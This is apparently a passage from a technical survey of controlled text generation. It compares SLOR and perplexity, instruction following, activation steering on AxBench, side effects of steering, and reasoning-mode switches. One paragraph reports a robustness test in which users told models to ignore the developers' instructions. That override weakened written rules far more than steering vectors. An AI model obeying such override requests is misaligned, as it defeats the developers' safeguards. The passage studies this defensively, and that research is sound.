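Here p(S) is the probability the language model assigns to the text S, u(S) is the product of the words' overall frequencies, and |S| is the number of tokens. Suppose a surname makes up one in a million words, and the model assigns it a probability of one in a thousand where it occurs. Perplexity counts this as a poor prediction, but SLOR counts it as a good one because the context made the name a thousand times more likely.

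Perplexity and SLOR ranked the systems very differently, mainly because of the large language models. On the sentiment task, Falcon with examples in the prompt had a perplexity of 4,326, compared with 75 for Prior CTG, but their SLOR scores were similar (11.7 and 12.0). When the large language models were excluded, the two measures agreed almost perfectly.

SLOR can also be misleading. CTRL had the best SLOR score on the topic task, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 89% for GeDi. Repetitive text is easy to predict, and predictable text scores better on both measures.

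### From labels to instructions

CTRL has no code for World, which shows the limits of a fixed list of labels. An instruction doesn't need such a list, so a user can ask for a reply that is "formal but not stiff, in under 80 words" even if nobody has ever labelled a text that way.

Models learn to follow instructions in much the same way as they learn labels. In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* (2023), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues used existing software to extract properties of ordinary texts, such as keywords, style and length, and turned them into written commands. They then trained a model to produce each text from its command. This is conditional training with a sentence as the label. Because the sentence is made of words the model has already learned, the model can also interpret commands it wasn't trained on.

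Models still do not always follow instructions. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) tested 12 kinds of format instructions that a program can check, such as "Include two sections". Without the instruction, 7 to 12% of answers met the requirement. With it, the rate was 62% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, 67% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 86% for Gemma 2 with 9 billion.

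Larger models generally do better, but exact length remains difficult. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 language models on requests for texts of up to 8,192 words. Most handled short lengths reasonably well but got much worse beyond a certain point. These models have no built-in word counter, unlike the headline systems of Kikuchi and colleagues, which received the remaining length at every step.

### How steering vectors did on AxBench

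Activation steering adds a vector λv to the hidden states as the model generates text. It also needs no prepared list of labels and leaves the prompt free for other uses. The simplest v is the average hidden state for texts with a concept minus the average for texts without it. Other methods train v directly or take it from a sparse autoencoder.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering vectors with prompting and fine-tuning. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, with 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. They tried each vector at 14 strengths on five questions, then tested the best strength on five others.

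The judge's three ratings, for the concept, the question and fluency, go into a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/Q + 1/F)

Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, and the score is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent essay about the requested concept therefore scores 0 if it ignores the question. This is stricter than an ordinary average, for the same reason that "both correct" is the stricter measure in the test with two attributes.

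The table also shows how well some of the methods could detect the concept in a text, measured by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing:

| Method | Steering score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained corrections to hidden states) | 0.741 | |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | 0.676 | |
| LoRA | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
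| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. In the last column, the difference of averages and the linear classifier are among the best detectors, which makes the weakness of simple vectors at steering more puzzling. Evidently, a direction that shows whether a concept is present doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

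Raising the strength didn't solve the problem. For every method, stronger vectors made the answers less relevant to the question.

The comparison favours prompting in one respect, because the Gemma models had already been trained to follow instructions, while each vector was built from 144 examples. That advantage still matters to someone choosing a method, because the ability to follow instructions comes with the model.

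### Better features and better training

Sparse autoencoders did badly partly because of the features the benchmark used. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features either respond to a concept in the input or change the output, and few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score. At one of the two layers tested, sparse autoencoders then beat every other method that works on hidden states.

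Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They matched features with the tags that people attach to posts on the Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For several forums, steering then worked about as well as LoRA had on AxBench. But prompting also improved with these simpler labels, and still worked better than steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is mainly useful in research, for testing whether a feature means what its label suggests. They also found that the judge gave some answers 0 for the requested topic when they clearly contained it, so the scores on this benchmark contain errors.

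*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a steering vector using two answers to each question, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other when the vector is added, and less likely than the other when the vector's direction is removed from the hidden state.

| Model | Prompt | Vector, ordinary training | Vector, paired answers |
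|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 |

The new training helped in every case, but by little in the larger models. Prompting remained ahead by about 0.2 to 0.3 points.

One clear advantage of vectors was that they were harder for users to override than written instructions. Wu and colleagues used each method to make models avoid content described by 20 simple rules, then had the user tell the model to ignore the developers' instructions. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 for avoiding the forbidden content while staying fluent and relevant. With Gemma 3 27B, a written instruction scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after, while a vector scored 0.734.

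The written instruction worked less well in larger models. It had scored 0.561 in Gemma 2 9B when placed first. A model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's instructions better. A vector isn't part of the text, so a user can't tell the model to disregard it. In the tests of MANCELLE, opposing input similarly removed most of a prompt's effect but little of a trained signal's. Without an attack, however, written instructions were better at keeping concepts out (1.258 against 1.031 in the 27B model, on a different set of concepts).

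### What a prompt does that a constant vector doesn't

Like a control vector, a steering prompt changes a model's hidden states. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this change by running a model on the same answer with and without the prompt and taking the difference in hidden states at each token. The difference was large at some tokens and very small at others.

A vector added everywhere with the same strength can't reproduce this. It has the weakness of a joined control vector, which pushes equally hard at "Sie" and at "Telefon". The remedy is also familiar. Noraset and colleagues had put gates into their dictionary model in 2016, and Heyman and Vandeputte made the strength depend on the hidden state:

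h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

The vector v gives the direction of the push, α is its overall strength, and w and b determine at which tokens it applies. Training adjusted v, w and b to make the hidden states resemble those under a prompt, using only answers in which the prompt had worked. This gave the method a chance to do better than the prompts it imitated.

Gemma 2 9B scored 1.120 on AxBench with a control vector in every layer, compared with 1.075 for prompting. With the 2B model, the lead was larger (0.871 against 0.731), but the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

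A second test asked models to act out traits such as flattery. It compared the methods at equal coherence, so that no method could win by writing strongly flavoured nonsense. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the average trait scores out of 100 were:

| Method | Trait score |
|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 |
| Strength depends on the token, one layer | 66.8 |
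| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 |
| Strength depends on the token, all layers | 92.5 |
| Prompt | 91.5 |

Varying the strength helped when the vector was applied in a single layer. Constant strength did slightly better in this model when every layer had a vector, though not in the other two models. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute the effect of a constant-strength vector to the appropriate tokens.

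Format instructions were harder. The best steering method met the requirement in 72% of cases with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 86% for the prompt. Some of these instructions contain a number, and one vector for "several sections" can't distinguish two sections from three. Combining steering with the prompt raised the rate to 93% with almost no loss of coherence. In a Mistral model, the same combination raised the rate from 62% to 86% but lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5.

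### Can changing one token replace a prompt?

A prompt is given once, at the start, while most steering methods intervene at every token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether this is necessary.

They began with a single attention head. Suppose that the last token of the question has an attention weight a_t and a value vector v_t, and that an added prompt token would have a_p and v_p. (The weights here are the ones before the head scales them to add up to one.) The head's output is the same if the existing token changes to have

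weight a_t + a_p and value (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

For example, if the old token has a weight of 2 and the new one has a weight of 1, the changed token needs a weight of 3 and a value that is two-thirds old and one-third new to have the same effect as both together.

This is possible if some change to the hidden state affects the token's weight but not its value, so the two can be set separately. Zhu and Zhu proved that under this condition an exact match always exists for a given query. The ratio of a_t to a_p may differ for the queries at other positions. If it does, the match holds for only some queries, and the error for the others grows at most in proportion to their distance from the matched ones. Longer prompts are harder to match.

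The proof covers one head in one layer, with everything else held fixed, so it doesn't show that steering one token can replace a prompt in a whole model. Based on this result, Zhu and Zhu tested applying ordinary steering vectors only to a short stretch of tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt, and then letting the model continue without steering.

Across four models and five tasks, steering only a few tokens, sometimes just one, often preserved much of the control while doing less harm to general abilities. It even worked for the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. This is probably because later tokens can still attend to the steered ones, and because the first steered words influence those that follow. For example, the first formal "Sie" in a German letter makes another more likely.

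### What else does steering change?

AxBench checks only whether an answer is fluent and on topic, so a higher score doesn't mean that a method is better overall. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for much more, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They compared 23 methods in two Gemma 2 models, trying many strengths for each method whose strength could be adjusted.

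Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. This includes Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which had beaten prompting on AxBench. The two results are compatible because the method adds more of the concept but makes the rest of the model's behaviour worse. Control and side effects both generally increased with steering strength. Methods that trained their vectors had better trade-offs than those that computed them from averages.

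Vectors made from English examples often still produced the concept when the question was in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, but the answers lost fluency and relevance more noticeably than answers to English questions did.

Unlike a prompt, a control vector has a numerical strength setting. A user can raise it gradually and push the effect further than a prompt can, if the side effects are acceptable. But using a vector requires access to the model's hidden states, which people who use a model through a company's website or API normally don't have.

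These benchmarks leave out older methods, such as teaching a model a set of attribute tokens during pretraining, and their fine-tuned models learned one concept at a time. They show that prompting is hard to beat in a model that already follows instructions, but not how prompting would compare with an attribute token if the same model had been trained on the token as thoroughly as on instructions.

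### Switches for reasoning

Fixed labels remain useful when there are only a few options and software often chooses between them. A clear recent example is a switch for *reasoning*, the steps that many current models write out before their answer. Reasoning helps with difficult problems but wastes time and money on easy ones.

According to the technical report for Qwen3, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2025, users can turn the model's reasoning on or off by adding /think or /no_think to a message. The developers trained the model on examples with each flag, in which the reply contained reasoning after /think and an empty reasoning section after /no_think. If a conversation contains several flags, the model follows the last one. This is conditional training, although the flags are ordinary text and so aren't attribute tokens in the strict sense.

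The developers also inserted flags at random into conversations and checked whether the model used the mode they indicated. Qwen3-32B used the right mode in 88.7% of cases after it had learned the two modes, and in 98.9% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

Such a high rate is less surprising than it would be for style, because the flag only decides whether the reasoning space at the very start of the reply stays empty. All the information in the label concerns a few tokens, which makes it the easiest kind of label to learn. The software can also enforce the choice by filling in the empty space itself, so the result doesn't depend on the model following the flag.

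But the developers gave up the combined design within months. In July 2025 they announced that they would train separate models for reasoning and for direct answers to get the best quality from each. Their technical report had already noted that the reasoning mode did slightly worse on difficult mathematics and programming tests after the training stages that added the second mode and broadened the model's abilities. The switch itself worked, but having one set of weights serve both modes was a problem.

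OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, also from 2025, have three reasoning levels instead of two. According to their model card, a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", selects low, medium or high. Higher levels make the reasoning longer on average. Like the scores in SteerLM, the level sets a tendency rather than a fixed number of tokens, so a hard problem at the low setting may still get more reasoning than an easy one at the high setting.

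By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also offered settings for reasoning effort or the number of reasoning tokens in the models they host. The companies document what a setting does for the user but not how it reaches the model, so controls that look the same from the outside may work differently. A setting could be a line of text (as in gpt-oss), a special token, a limit that the surrounding software enforces, or a choice between different models.
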